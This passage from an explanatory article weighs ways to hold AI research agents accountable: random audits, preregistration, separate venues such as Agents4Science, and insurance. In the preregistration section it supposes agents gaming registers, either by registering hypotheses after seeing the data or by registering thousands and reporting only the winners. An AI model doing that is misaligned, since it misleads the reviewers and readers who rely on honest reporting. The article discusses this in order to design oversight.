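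An audit can also deter cheating. A cheat who gains *G* and faces a penalty *F* with probability *q* expects to lose *qF*, so the penalty deters a calculating person only if *qF* > *G*. If one cheat in 20 gets caught, the penalty must exceed 20 times the gain, or 19 times if being caught also means losing the gain. If a fabricated paper brings its author a $10,000 bonus that the author would keep even if caught, the penalty would have to exceed $200,000.

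Few institutions could impose a penalty that large on an individual. Dismissal might be severe enough for a professor, but not for a student who is about to leave research, and a paper mill can close and reopen under another name. Very large penalties would also be disastrous for anyone wrongly found guilty. Catching more cheats would be better, since catching one in four reduces the necessary penalty to just over four times the gain from cheating. But neither larger penalties nor better detection would do much to deter an author who believes that her agent's analysis is correct.

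Mo suggests lighter oversight for agents that people have verified extensively in a particular field. This would save auditors time, but an agent's good record may no longer apply after the developer changes the model. A doctor also cannot tell from a sample of audited papers whether the paper she is reading is sound.

### Preregistration for research agents

Sampling published papers cannot reveal how many attempts the organisation discarded. Bisht and colleagues recommend a central repository where researchers would register every hypothesis an AI system generates. In the usual form of preregistration, researchers also fix the main outcome and the analysis before anyone sees the results.

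This matters more for agents than for people because agents can try many more analyses. Someone who runs 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist, at the usual 5% threshold, has a 64% chance of getting at least one statistically significant result. Mo imagines an agent exploring 10,000 configurations overnight. Readers of the resulting paper might see only the best one.

The number of attempts can matter in mathematics too. OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems, and Sutherland wants the company to publish the thousands that the model failed to solve. Those failures have no bearing on whether a result with a faithful Lean proof is true, but they may affect how likely the other results are to be true. In a hypothetical case, a model solves 300 of 4,000 problems and writes wrong proofs for the rest, and screening misses 2% of the wrong proofs. Then 74 of the 374 published results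 are wrong, or about one in five. If the model had tried only 600 problems and solved the same 300, six of the 306 published results would be wrong.

A register helps only if somebody compares it with the paper. Ben Goldacre and colleagues did this for 67 clinical trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 had misreporting serious enough for a letter of correction. The journals published 23 of the letters. Agents add further problems. An agent that has already read the data can register a hypothesis that the data already support. Another could register thousands of hypotheses and let its operator mention only the successful ones. The repository would therefore need to record when the agent gained access to the data and show all of an operator's registrations.

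### Separate venues

Another approach is to keep AI-led research apart from other papers. Agents4Science, an online conference that James Zou of Stanford University and colleagues held in October 2025, required an AI system to be the first author of every paper and allowed people to be co-authors. Authors had to describe how much of each stage the AI had done, and the organisers made papers and reviews public. AI systems reviewed the submissions first, and human experts then assessed the strongest. The conference accepted 48 of more than 300 submissions.

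Risa Wechsler, a Stanford astrophysicist who reviewed some of the papers, said they were technically correct but neither interesting nor important. Min Min Fong, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, presented a study of car towing in San Francisco. The AI helped speed up the computation but kept giving the wrong date for a change in the city's towing fees. Fong found the mistake by checking the original source.

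Her example suggests that the conference did not replace human accountability, since she still had to check the facts. The conference's main advantage was that authors had no reason to hide their use of AI, unlike those who submit to ordinary journals. Readers who go to a separate venue also know to expect AI-generated work, but those who find a paper through a citation or a search engine may not.

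### Who explains, corrects and pays

| Proposal | Who explains | Who corrects | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Anyone who has studied the proof | The authors | Nobody |
| Research objects | The authors, with help from the log | The authors, more easily | Nobody |
| AICID | The operator, if able | The operator | Nobody, but it shows whom to pursue |
| Organisation with a bond or insurance | Its staff or chosen experts | Its staff | The organisation or insurer |
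| Random audit | Auditors, but only about faults | The audited organisation | Whoever the auditor penalises |
| Preregistration | The authors, with help from the plan | The authors | Nobody |
| Separate venue | Human co-authors | Human co-authors | Nobody |

Mathematics is the field best suited to formal verification. A journal could accept a theorem whose proof nobody fully understands if experts confirmed the formal statement and someone compared the Lean proof with the text. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London says AI companies are doing only part of this. Until mathematicians can explain such a proof, they will know the theorem is true but may learn little from it.

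Logs and random audits are more useful in computational research, because rerunning code takes little effort. Formal verification can show that a program meets its specification, but if the specification named the wrong column, the verified program would have the same error as the drug study, so someone who knows the data still has to read the specification.

Laboratory work is much harder to audit. If repeating an experiment takes three months, checking 60 papers would take 15 years of work. A funder could more realistically require preregistration and raw instrument files, and pay to repeat a few of the experiments whose results other researchers most rely on. An organisation that runs automated laboratories could post a bond to cover part of that cost.

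Clinical research needs several of these measures at once because an error can injure people before anyone notices it. Trials already have public registers, and journals could have an independent statistician compare the agent's code with the registered plan. Some clinical trial insurance already pays injured participants without requiring them to prove negligence. Similar insurance could compensate someone like the drug study's injured patient, but it would have to cover people who received the treatment after publication, and the insurer would probably insist on knowing who had checked the regression.
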